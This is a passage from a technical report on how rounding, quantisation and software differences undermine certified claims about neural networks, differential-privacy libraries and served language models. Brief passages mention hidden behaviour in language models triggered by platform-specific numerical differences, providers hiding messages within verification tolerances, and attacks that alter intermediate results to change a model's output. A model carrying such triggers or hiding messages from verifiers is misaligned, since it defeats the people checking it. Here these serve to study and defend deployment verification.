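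Other verified properties can change too. For a network that predicted students' mathematics grades, the researchers computed the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students identical except for gender. The difference was already substantial and grew as the number of bits fell. A fairness certificate issued before quantisation may therefore be false afterwards.

### Fixing the order of operations

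The most direct remedy is to make the deployed program perform its floating-point operations in the same order every time and to compute the verifier's bounds in that order. Interval bounds are then practically sound, according to the first result of Szász and colleagues. The verifier must also use the deployed network's number format and rounding rule, and the developer must keep the hardware, library versions and batch size the same.

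Existing software only partly supports this. TensorFlow has a setting that selects the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, so repeated runs give the same results. But the available algorithms vary between GPU models, so results can still differ from one GPU model to another. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch and Keras also let users fix the choice of algorithm, but the standard software for running ONNX files does not. None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested took the deployment environment into account, so a developer who fixed the order of operations would still need to adapt the verifier.

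A fixed order usually makes the network slower, because the fastest algorithm may be unavailable and parallel parts of the program must wait for each other. In their experiments on graph networks, Shanmugavelu and colleagues replaced the variable operation with a repeatable one. They warn that doing this throughout the standard software would take extensive rewriting, and that the result might be too slow.

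Higher precision does not guarantee that a network gives the same output on every processor. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one classifier on a range of CPUs, it gave nine different outputs in single precision and four in double precision. Half precision reduced the number to three, but which processors agreed with each other seemed almost random.

### Allowing for every order

A verifier can instead add an allowance that covers all orders, without finding the worst one. This is how Murray bounds rounding errors in the certifier for networks with limited rates of change. If a program adds n products, and no number is too small for the format's full precision, the error in the result is at most

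((1 + u)^n − 1) · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

where u is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double precision. The formula depends on the sizes of the products but not on their order. Murray's full bound has an extra term for very small numbers.

For the terms 2^53, 1 and −2^53, the sizes add up to about 2^54 and the first factor is about 3 · 2^−53, so the allowance is about 6. The exact sum is 1, so the computed sum must lie between about −5 and 7. This range includes both 0 and 1 but is much wider than the interval [0, 2] that a verifier gets by following the deployed order. Such wide ranges help explain why Murray's certifier lost so many CIFAR-10 certificates.

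Szász and colleagues expected that practically sound verification would take too much computation to be practical without strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Murray's method is fast and doesn't assume a particular order of operations, but it makes other assumptions. The hardware must round the result of each operation to the nearest number in the stated format. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because computing them involves further rounding. The bound also doesn't cover Winograd convolutions, which transform the inputs and weights before multiplying them and so compute different products.

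### Fixed-point networks

Quantisation produces fixed-point networks, in which the order of addition does not affect the result because integer sums are exact as long as they do not overflow. The product of two 8-bit numbers needs 16 bits, and a sum of n such products needs at most about 17 + log₂(n) bits. A 32-bit total can therefore hold the sum of about 32,000 products, which is enough for many layers.

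The program still has to round each total to 8 bits before the next layer. Every device must use the same rounding rule, because rounding down and rounding to the nearest unit give different networks. Schlögl and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversion to fixed-point arithmetic removed all the differences between platforms. But *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021) describes integer networks on Android phones whose results still depended on the device's software. Developers who needed to replay a car's decisions exactly would have had to track every device driver version and test each deployment.

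Fixed-point networks are also harder to verify. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. For exact ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, which researchers generally believe is easier. One reason for the difference is that an exact ReLU consists of two straight lines, while its quantised version is a staircase with very many steps. The hardness proof allows more complicated output conditions than a normal robustness claim, so verifying robustness alone might be easier.

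The running times reflect this difficulty. Giacobbe and colleagues' method took up to 16 hours to find an attack on their digit classifier, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes. Henzinger and colleagues simplified the logical formulas and tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. Their median time was 5 seconds, compared with 2,798 seconds for the earlier method using the same underlying solver. They solved every problem at the smallest distance they tried, but only 55.7% at four times that distance. Clothing images were harder, with 40.9% solved at the largest distance, even though all these networks were very small.

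Another approach is to verify the original network and separately bound how far quantisation can move its outputs. *QEBVerif* (2022) computes such a bound. Suppose a verifier proves a margin of at least 0.5 and quantisation changes each score by at most 0.1. The quantised network's margin is then at least 0.3, so the certificate still holds. If each score could change by 0.3, the margin might fall to −0.1, and the proof would fail even if the quantised network were robust.

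Developers can also prepare for verification during training. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) presents a training method that accounts for quantised arithmetic, so that the finished network is easier to certify. The method helps a company that is still designing its model, but an assessor who receives a finished model has to verify it as it is.

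### Checking the software between the model and the chip

Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the verified model and the running program the "implementation gap". Part of this gap arises before the program runs, because developers convert many networks to the ONNX format largely by hand, and no tool proves that the converted network is the same as the original. The format's documentation also lacks precise mathematical definitions of some operations. Convolution is described as little more than an operation that takes an input and a filter and computes the output, so two programs can follow the description and still compute different things. A working group is developing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

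In principle, an assessor could verify the low-level code itself. General-purpose software verifiers can analyse the actual operations in the order they run, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code. The assessor would also need the source code of every library involved, and hardware companies often keep theirs private.

In the long term, Cordeiro and colleagues propose a single programming language in which developers write both the network and the properties it must satisfy. The compiler would reject a program that used floating-point numbers where the proof relied on real numbers. For programs to use fast mathematical libraries, someone would have to verify today's libraries or generate replacements from the specification. As a more realistic first step, they suggest that each tool come with a formal description of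 what it does and, ideally, a proof that its output matches that description.

Until such tools exist, a developer can at least record the environment. Schlögl and colleagues recommend documenting the exact hardware and publishing high-precision intermediate results for comparison. The record should also include batch size, which affects the answers of language models as well, according to *The Integer Alibi* (2026). If the certificate depends on a fixed order of operations, an assessor can run the same inputs in the verified and deployed environments and compare the outputs bit by bit. Any difference shows that the two programs do not perform the same arithmetic. Identical outputs are weaker evidence because they cover only the inputs and conditions the assessor tried.

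## Testing an implementation for a broken guarantee

Testing can show that a guarantee is broken but cannot prove that it holds. Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible output, so a single output that is too likely on one dataset compared with its neighbour disproves the guarantee. Testing a thousand pairs without finding such an output still leaves all the other pairs unchecked. Similarly, a benchmark can expose a verifier's false proofs but cannot show that its next proof is valid.

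Each kind of test also detects only some faults. A sampler can pass a test of its average but fail a test of its distribution. It can also pass both and still have gaps in its possible outputs that identify the dataset.

### A biased sampler with a correct proof

OpenDP draws whole-number noise with the method of Canonne and colleagues, which uses only whole numbers and exact fractions. When OpenDP released version 0.14, it announced privacy proofs for all its mechanisms that add noise. But the noise in version 0.14.0 was biased. Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026) discovered the bias while studying the role of randomness in differential privacy, and describe it in *Detection and Resolution of Periodic Artifacts in OpenDP's Discrete Laplace Sampler*.

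They drew a million noise values for a count with ε = 0.1, which gives the noise a scale of 10, and plotted a histogram with one bar for each whole number. Some bars were too tall or too short, in a pattern that repeated at regular intervals on both sides of zero. Wider bars would have hidden the pattern. It remained when they supplied the library with random numbers from a quantum generator, so the cause had to be in the calculation.

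The sampler consists of small routines that call one another. The researchers changed the code to record an output from every routine during each of a million draws, then compared each routine's outputs with the distribution it should have. The routine that draws uniform whole numbers passed. The others gave these results:

| Routine | Distance from expected average, in standard deviations | Fit to the expected distribution |
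|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, which sets the sign | 0.58 | Good |
| Coin with probability 1/10 | 0.66 | Good |
| Coin with probability e^(−x) | 11.3 | Bad |
| Count of successes, x = 1 | 0.96 | Good |
| Count of successes, x = 1/10 | 3.99 | Bad |
| Finished Laplace noise | −0.68 | Bad |

The test ran the e^(−x) coin with x from 0 to 9/10, in steps of 1/10. The coin should have come up "yes" with an average probability of 0.6643, but the observed rate was 0.6696. A test that checked only the average of the finished noise would have missed this error, because the random sign makes errors above and below zero cancel.

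### One wrong division

To produce "yes" with probability e^(−x), the routine runs trials with success probabilities x, x/2, x/3 and so on, so it must divide a fraction by a whole number. OpenDP did this division with dashu, a Rust library for exact arithmetic.

To divide a/b by k, let g be the largest whole number that divides both a and k. The result has numerator a/g and denominator b · (k/g). According to Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues, dashu computed the denominator as (b/g) · k instead. The two formulas give different results when g does not divide b evenly, because whole-number division drops the remainder.

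When 2/5 is divided by 2, g is 2 and the new numerator is 1. The correct denominator is 5 · (2/2) = 5, which gives 1/5. The faulty formula divides 5 by 2, drops the remainder to get 2, and multiplies by 2 to get 4, which gives 1/4. For x = 2/5, the second trial therefore succeeded with probability 1/4 instead of 1/5.

The faulty formula, applied to all ten values of x, predicts an average "yes" rate of 0.6695, almost exactly the rate observed. The formula also explains why the count with x = 1 passed. The numerator is then 1, which shares no factor with any divisor, so every division was correct.

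This was a fault in rational arithmetic, not floating-point arithmetic. The sampler used exact fractions to avoid rounding, and its published proof was correct, but the proof assumed that dividing a fraction gives the right answer. The source code OpenDP published with the repaired version includes a separate proof document for each routine, including the coin that failed. Someone reading such a document would have had no reason to suspect the division. A machine-checked proof of the running code would have had to cover the division or list its correctness as an assumption.

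The fault was in dashu 0.4, released in January 2024. A fix was added to dashu's development code on 13 February 2024, but Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues found that no official release had included it. After they contacted OpenDP, one of its developers reported the division error to dashu on 19 February 2026. OpenDP replaced the division with its own code in version 0.14.2, on 10 March, and added more statistical tests across the library. Dashu's fraction package has since reached version 0.6.0. Teams that depend on it can check whether their version has the fault by dividing 2/5 by 2.

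The researchers also wrote a replacement for the faulty coin, using a different method. It compares a random 128-bit fraction with upper and lower limits on e^(−x), and tightens the limits until the fraction lies outside them. Both this replacement and OpenDP's repair passed the tests, which is good evidence that the fault was in that coin. The replacement's probabilities can still be wrong by up to 2^−128, because the random fraction has only 128 bits, but no statistical test could detect an error that small.

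### Did the bias break the privacy guarantee?

Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues ran a million private counts on each of two datasets, with 10,000 and 10,001 records, and compared how often each output occurred. For ε = 0.1, the ratio of an output's probabilities on the two datasets must lie between about 0.905 and 1.105. With the faulty sampler, more outputs fell outside these limits than chance would explain, but the number was consistent with chance after either repair. The researchers call the privacy violation a conjecture based on this evidence because they did not fully analyze the privacy loss.

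The error can be calculated more directly from the faulty formula. The sampler builds the size of the noise from a multiple of 10 and a remainder r between 0 and 9, which it should keep with probability e^(−r/10). Because of the wrong division, it kept a remainder of 8 with probability 0.516 instead of 0.449, and 9 with probability 0.396 instead of 0.407. Noise values ending in 8 were therefore about 14% too common, which accounts for much of the regular pattern.

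Noise of 8 was also about 1.305 times as likely as noise of 9. If one more person joins the dataset, an output that needed noise of 9 now needs noise of 8, so its probability rises by that factor. The guarantee allows a factor of only 1.105. If dashu's division worked as described, the real ε in this setting was at least ln(1.305), or about 0.27, not the claimed 0.1. This failure is much milder than the one Mironov found, where a single output could rule out a dataset.

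### How many samples a test needs

The number of samples needed depends on the size of the bias. If a coin should come up "yes" with probability p, the observed rate over n draws has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a bias of d to equal three standard deviations, the test needs

n = 9 · p(1 − p) / d²

draws. With p = 0.6643 and d = 0.0053, n is about 71,000. Even then, chance would push the observed rate below the three-standard-deviation limit in about half of all tests. To catch the bias 95% of the time, a tester needs about 170,000 draws.

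With 1,000 draws, the standard deviation is 0.015, nearly three times the bias, so a quick test would probably have missed it. Because d is squared in the formula, a bias half as large needs four times as many draws. A bias of one in a million would need about two trillion draws.

Correct code can also fail a test by chance. A histogram of a million discrete Laplace values at this scale has nearly 280 usable bars. If a tester rejects the sampler whenever any bar is more than three standard deviations from its expected height, a correct sampler fails about half the time. Developers who run tests after every change therefore have to set wider limits or accept a few outlying bars, which makes small violations easier to miss.

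More samples do not help if the histogram's bars are too wide to show the fault. There are 2^52 (about 4.5 quadrillion) double-precision numbers between 1 and 2. If a sampler could never produce two thirds of them, but the gaps were spread evenly and the total probability was unchanged, a bar covering the whole interval would have the right height. Very narrow bars would not work either. In a million draws, almost none of the possible numbers appear, so a number the sampler cannot produce looks the same as one it happened not to produce.

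A test aimed at a particular fault can need far fewer samples. In the libraries with the coarser-grid fault that Desfontaines describes, about a quarter of the outputs at noise scale 1 revealed the answer, so twenty draws would include at least one such output 99.7% of the time. Finding the gaps left by a logarithm takes more analysis, because the tester has to work out which outputs the sampler can produce.

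### Auditing a program from its outputs

A black-box audit needs no knowledge of the program's code. The auditor runs the program many times on two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, and tries to tell from each output which dataset produced it. Let T be the share of runs on D′ that the auditor correctly attributes to D′, and F the share of runs on D wrongly attributed to D′. The privacy guarantee requires

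T ≤ e^ε · F + δ.

Measured values of T and F therefore give a lower limit on the real ε. If T is 0.6, F is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the real ε is at least ln(6), or about 1.8, before allowing for sampling error. A program with a stated ε of 1 would then fail the audit. The audit measures only how well the outputs separate the datasets, so it can't show whether the cause is a gap in the noise, an understated sensitivity or a mistake in the program's logic.

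The number of runs limits how large a failure the audit can demonstrate. Even if the auditor identifies every run correctly, with N runs on D, F could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence, so the audit can show only that ε is at least about ln(N/3). This bound is 5.8 for a thousand runs and 12.7 for a million, even if the program leaks everything and no finite ε is correct.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If outputs that reveal the dataset have a total probability of 10^−5, the auditor needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. A total probability of 10^−12 also breaks a pure guarantee, but no practical audit would find the failure. When auditing a training method, each run may require training another model, so researchers have worked on audits that need fewer runs.

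In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) cite a 2018 result by Gilbert and McMillan that auditing an algorithm without assumptions about its structure is computationally intractable. They add that the work required grows quickly when a program combines many private steps, and that auditors can't tell from a failed audit which step was at fault.

The auditor must also choose the right datasets. *Robustness and testing* describes a tester for a database system that computes private sums and averages. The tester generated small datasets with values spread evenly across the permitted range, removed records to make neighbouring datasets, and compared histograms of the outputs. It caught a mistake in the averages. The developers had corrected the noise for sums, but the code for averages reused those sums and needed a different amount of noise.

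The developers fixed the coding mistake that the tester had caught in the averages, but Alex Kulesza later found, through a mathematical argument rather than testing, that the published algorithm was not private even with the right noise for the sum. The algorithm divides a noisy sum by the exact number of records. If one dataset contains a single zero and another contains two zeros, the noise is divided by 1 for the first and by 2 for the second. Results very close to zero are therefore twice as likely with two records, however much noise the program adds, so any claimed ε below about 0.69 is false.

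### Running the code twice with the same randomness

Cebere and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by looking inside the program. Private programs usually alternate between routines that add noise and ordinary code that prepares data or processes noisy results. Apart from the values passed to the noise routines, nothing in the ordinary code should depend on private data. The test has three steps:

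1. Run the program on D, and record the settings, input and output of every noise routine, along with the state of the random number generator.
2. Run it on D′ with the same random state. Whenever the program calls a noise routine, return the output recorded in step 1 instead of drawing new noise.
3. Compare the two runs. The inputs to each noise routine may differ by at most the claimed sensitivity, and everything else should be identical.

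The tester reuses the recorded outputs because different noise in one step would change all the later steps, and the tester could not distinguish that change from a leak. In *Research post*, Erb and Fitzsimons describe a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. The noise routine receives 6 for three records and 8 for four. That difference of 2 exceeds the assumed sensitivity, so two runs are enough to expose the mistake.

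The team applied this method to 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations, including these:

| Library | Fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limited extreme values in a copy of the data, then used the original |
| Diffprivlib | Used the lower limit of a range where it needed the larger of the two limits |
| Private-PGM | Claimed too low a sensitivity for a score that one record can change by 4 |
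| Synthcity | Added no noise at all under certain settings |
| MOSTLY AI | Spent ε twice on the same column but counted it once |
| dpmm | Took the range of possible values from the private data |
| Opacus | Calculated the batch size from the private number of records |

Developers seem to have introduced the Private-PGM mistake when they moved the algorithm from its research code, which had the correct sensitivity. The Opacus fault matters mainly for small datasets, and someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. Several mistakes came from confusion about whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding a record, which makes the number of records private, or by replacing one.

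### How many of the faults were numerical?

Cebere and colleagues give a headline figure of 13 violations, but their table of results marks 12. Six of these let private data affect code that should not depend on it, four concern sensitivity or privacy accounting, and two concern the amount of noise. None of the violations they describe is a rounding fault. One of the 12, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the privacy accounting too cautious and so does not harm privacy.

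The team listed failures with special floating-point values separately. They tested ten algorithms from six libraries with infinity and with "not a number" (NaN), the result of undefined calculations such as 0/0. Seven of the ten mishandled both. NaN gets past many clipping routines because the test for whether a value is above the limit returns false for NaN. A single NaN can then turn the sum into NaN, which reveals that the record was there even after noise is added. These faults are numerical but do not involve rounding, and checking the input fixes them.

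Cebere and colleagues conclude that most privacy violations come from how developers combine noise routines, and call them "logic bugs, not statistical ones". Their results show that such mistakes are common, even in libraries by experienced teams. The results are weak evidence that rounding faults are rare, because the basic audit method assumes that the noise routines are correct. They found no violation in JAX-Privacy, for example, although it uses an ordinary floating-point Gaussian sampler without a proof. Erb and Fitzsimons make an exception for floating-point problems, which they call "a separate circle of hell". Casacuberta and colleagues, who looked specifically at summation, found faults in essentially every library.

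The method could detect a summation fault if the tester supplied the right data. With the 33 records whose sum jumps by 32 times the claimed sensitivity, the comparison would show that the inputs to the noise routine differ by too much. Cebere and colleagues included values near the largest floating-point number to provoke overflow, but randomly chosen records would almost never produce a worst case for rounding.

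Erb and Fitzsimons's basic method assumes that noise routines are correct, which they consider reasonable because developers can use vetted libraries such as OpenDP. The bias in OpenDP's own sampler makes that assumption less safe. For routines that a tester does not trust, an extension samples each one separately, using the inputs recorded from the two runs. They say that a few thousand samples are enough for a simple noise routine. That would expose a large error, but not the one in OpenDP. Even a tester who knew which output to watch would need about 30,000 draws on each dataset for the excess in that output's probability ratio to reach three standard deviations.

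The two-run test can also miss a fault that appears only with certain data or in one run out of 10,000. The developers have to mark the values that should stay the same, and the tester has to control the random number generator, which is difficult with hardware randomness or when many machines share the work. Still, the team audited all 12 libraries in a few days, and several maintainers have agreed to run the tests routinely. For the effort it takes, the two-run test is probably the best one to try first on a privacy program whose source code is available.

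### Choosing a test

Testing each part separately can miss a fault in how two correct parts fit together. *Robustness and testing* gives an example with Mironov's snapping mechanism, which rounds noisy answers to a coarse grid. Many systems publish a group's count only if the noisy count reaches a threshold, to hide very small groups. Suppose the threshold is 20 and the grid is the multiples of 4. A noisy count of 18.5 should stay hidden, but the mechanism rounds it to 20 and the system publishes it. If the developers calculated δ for unrounded noise, the real δ is larger than they claim. They can fix this by comparing the unrounded count with the threshold, which is safe because nobody sees the unrounded count.

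The choice of test also depends on access, because an outsider who can only submit data and read the results can run only black-box audits. The other tests below need the source code or a way to run parts of the implementation separately.

| Suspected fault | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased whole-number noise | Compare a large sample from each routine with its exact distribution | The number of draws grows with the inverse square of the bias |
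| Gaps in floating-point noise | Work out which outputs are possible on each of two neighbouring datasets | Each sampling method needs its own analysis |
| Sensitivity too low because of a logic error | Run the code twice with the same randomness | The chosen datasets must trigger the error |
| Sensitivity too low because of rounding | Run the code twice on data designed to produce large rounding errors | Ordinary data rarely trigger the fault |
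| Code that depends on private data | Run the code twice with the same randomness | Developers must mark what should stay the same |
| Mishandled infinity, NaN or overflow | Feed extreme and special values to every input | Any input left out remains untested |
| Large leak of unknown cause | Black-box audit | Needs many runs and does not locate the fault |
| Flawed algorithm or proof | Mathematical review | Does not check the code |

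## Judging a certified claim about a large language model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most claims about such models that rest on a proof or a statistical bound are of three kinds: that training protected the privacy of the people whose data it used, that the model a company serves is the one it evaluated, and that the model behaves in a certain way. The privacy proofs assume ideal random noise. Checks on a served model either reproduce the arithmetic exactly or assume a limit on how much results can differ between computers running the same model. Proofs about behaviour usually treat the network as a function computed without rounding error.

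### Privacy of the training data

*VaultGemma* (2025) claims that Google's one-billion-parameter differentially private model satisfies ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 · 10^−10 for any one training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring the tiny allowance δ, this means that an observer who starts at even odds about whether a given sequence was in the training data could end up at most 88% sure.

The guarantee protects a sequence, not a person or a document. The developers cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also included some documents up to seven times in the training mixture, and each repeated sequence counts separately under the guarantee. For text that appears in seven sequences, the general rule for groups of records gives only ε = 14 (e^14 is about 1.2 million) and δ of about 2 · 10^−5. The real privacy loss may be much smaller, but the guarantee does not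 show that. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, came from earlier Gemma models and is not private.

Training took 100,000 steps. In each step, the program computed 64 partial gradients and added Gaussian noise to each one, using the clipping and noise code from JAX-Privacy. There is no proof that the library's sampler produces noise close enough to ideal Gaussian noise. The developers do not state the number format of the noise or which generator supplied the random bits.

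The gap between ideal and computed noise would be hard to close with the general allowance for rounding, which adds (1 + e^ε)ν to δ if the probabilities are off by at most ν. By a rough calculation, if Google let δ double, ν could be at most about 1.3 · 10^−11 for the whole training run, which used about 6.4 quadrillion draws (64 per parameter in each step). If the errors add up, each draw could be off by only 2 · 10^−27. A sampler that makes each draw from 53 random bits is far too coarse, because every value's probability is a multiple of about 10^−16. The claim would need a different kind of proof, such as one for a sampler that rounds ideal noise to a grid.

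The developers also tested VaultGemma for leaks by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised some. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but it cannot confirm that ε is 2.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

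A company may evaluate a model on one set of machines and serve it on another. The simplest way to check that the model behaves the same on both would be to send them the same prompt and compare the answers. Language models normally choose each token at random according to computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so the answers ought to be identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many evaluations, regression tests and systems in which one model grades another rely on getting identical answers at temperature zero.

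In practice the answers often differ because of rounding. Take the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total that rounds down to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and shows how such differences affect a model's choice of words. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the two answers can differ greatly.

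Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, with two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. This is how much the scores varied on a mathematics contest, as a standard deviation in percentage points:

| Model | bfloat16 | Half precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
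| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two models reason at length before answering, which gives small differences more chances to change a token. The standard deviation of their answer lengths was more than 9,000 tokens in bfloat16. The contest has only 30 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the first model's score varied by only 1.04 points in bfloat16. It still varied by 0.12 points in single precision, so more digits make token changes much rarer but do not prevent them.

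Users of a shared service see this variation even when nobody changes the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of it to batch size. A server groups requests that arrive together, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software then adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. In one test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time.

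The effect also occurs at temperatures above zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei chip. In all four models they tested, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly between runs, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. A model that usually gives one token a probability near 1 will therefore seem more stable than one that often splits the probability among several tokens, even if both have the same rounding errors.

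The software that runs a trained model, called an inference engine, can also affect its test scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) surveys 200 of these engines and treats the choice of engine as an unreported source of variation. It also cites security research in which numerical differences between platforms activated hidden behaviour in language models. An evaluation on one platform can miss such behaviour, as Szász and colleagues showed with their altered digit classifiers.

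Developers can remove the effect of batch size with routines that add in the same order for every batch. Thinking Machines Lab used such routines to get identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5%, while Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts it at about 20%. The two figures may describe different parts of the work. Cankaya also cites the AI company DeepSeek's claim that its own version barely slows text generation. These routines make outputs repeatable on one installation, but a verifier with a different type of GPU can still get different answers.

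### Comparing answers within a tolerance

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, accept that answers from honest providers will differ slightly, and measure how much. Their main method requires the provider to share the random seed used to choose tokens. Most inference engines choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed the noise is the same, so only numerical differences in the scores can change the choice.

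The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model. This takes one pass, which is usually several times faster than generating the answer. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen. If the provider chose the same token, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty is the gap between the two tokens' totals. For example, if "have" gets 12.40, "know" gets 12.37, and the provider chose "know", the penalty is 0.03, which rounding could explain. A penalty of 3 would suggest a different model or setting. The verifier averages the penalties over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

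More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. An honest answer of 500 tokens can therefore contain up to about ten mismatches, and requiring an exact match would reject nearly every long answer. The averages still separated honest services from altered ones well. Providers can save money by storing a model's weights in 4 bits, and the method detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits is a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

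The basic method could not reliably detect the two smallest changes to a 30-billion-parameter model when the honest runs came from several kinds of installation. One change raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The other was a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely options. The verifier could detect both within a few thousand tokens when it used the same type of GPU and software as the provider. Giving more weight to rare, large penalties also helped.

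For the 30-billion-parameter model, an honest setup that used a different inference engine produced penalties about as large as those from the 8-bit memory. Karvonen and colleagues left this setup out of their standard comparison, because a tolerance wide enough to accept it would also have accepted the 8-bit memory. Someone always has to decide which differences are acceptable, and a claim that a service "passed DiFR" means little unless readers know what was decided.

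Even with a well-chosen tolerance, the test has limits. It averages over a large batch of tokens, so a provider could alter one important answer without changing the result much. The verifier needs the model's weights, so customers of most closed models cannot run the test. A customer can do without the shared seed by testing at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could then run the right model only for temperature-zero requests. Providers could also hide messages in the choices that the tolerance permits. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit how much information leaks this way but cannot reduce it to zero.

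### Bounding the error of each operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the model, such as one matrix multiplication. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, input and output, so that nobody can change them later. Anyone who doubts the result can recompute it. If the two results differ by too much, the parties divide the calculation into sections, find the first section where they disagree, and divide that section again, until one operation remains. Both parties agree on its inputs, so only that operation needs judging.

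One way to judge a certified claim is with a proven bound on rounding error, like the one in Murray's certifier, which covers every order of addition. For a sum of 4,096 numbers in single precision, the error is at most about 0.00024 times the sum of their absolute values. Yao and colleagues also use a tighter bound, which grows with the square root of the number of terms rather than the number itself. For the same sum, it gives a factor of about 0.000015, but it holds only with a stated confidence of at least 99.93% for each sum, and it assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero. These assumptions can fail, as in Mironov's example of a billion tiny subtractions, where every error was in the same direction.

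The other way is to set the limits by measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded how far the results of each operation differed, and set the limits at three times the largest differences. For language models, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the proven ones. A committee recomputes the disputed operation and votes on whether the provider stayed within the limits, so the verdict is reliable only if most members are honest.

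They then tried to change a model's output by altering its intermediate results within the permitted limits. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, up to 12.6% of attempts succeeded under the worst-case bound and up to 2.4% under the tighter one. None succeeded under the measured limits, which also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. The measured limits look like the better defence, but a stronger attack might succeed against them, and because they were calibrated on a small sample, an honest run on a new GPU or library might exceed them. The proven worst-case bound avoids both problems, but it is loose enough for some attacks to succeed.

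Yao and colleagues do not combine the bounds into one for the whole model, because worst-case errors grow too fast from layer to layer. TAO can therefore show that every step was acceptable without showing that the final answer is the one an exact calculation would give. If two tokens are nearly tied, acceptable errors can still change which one the model picks, so Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tie-breaking rule in advance. Without a dispute, the settings that TAO needs slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. In a dispute, the challenger had to do between 0.4 and 1.24 times the computation of running the model once. These experiments used single precision, whereas providers commonly serve language models in 16-bit formats.

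### Reproducing the arithmetic exactly

A verifier who can reproduce every rounding error needs no tolerance. The main obstacle is the Tensor Core, the part of an Nvidia GPU that multiplies matrices, because Nvidia does not fully document its arithmetic. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out this arithmetic by feeding in matrices designed to reveal one detail at a time. For example, to find how many digits the hardware keeps, they added 1, −1 and a tiny third number, which they shrank until it vanished from the answer.

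They found that the A100 generation adds the running total and the first eight products together, then adds the next eight. The newer H100 generation adds all sixteen products at once and keeps one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. Murray's certifier and TAO's proven bounds both assume rounding to nearest, so neither covers a model that runs on Tensor Cores unless someone adapts the bounds.

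Badash and colleagues wrote an ordinary CPU program that follows the same steps. It matched the GPU bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. It also reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, taking 41 to 53 seconds for each. That is slow, but an auditor needs to repeat a disputed calculation only once. The researchers left attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) and complete models for later work.

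They say that a verifier needs to know only which GPU did the work. That may be true of a single Tensor Core instruction, but a complete model's output also depends on how the software divides large matrices and orders the pieces. Their opening example suggests this, since a sum of four products gave 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S even though they found the same Tensor Core structure in both generations.

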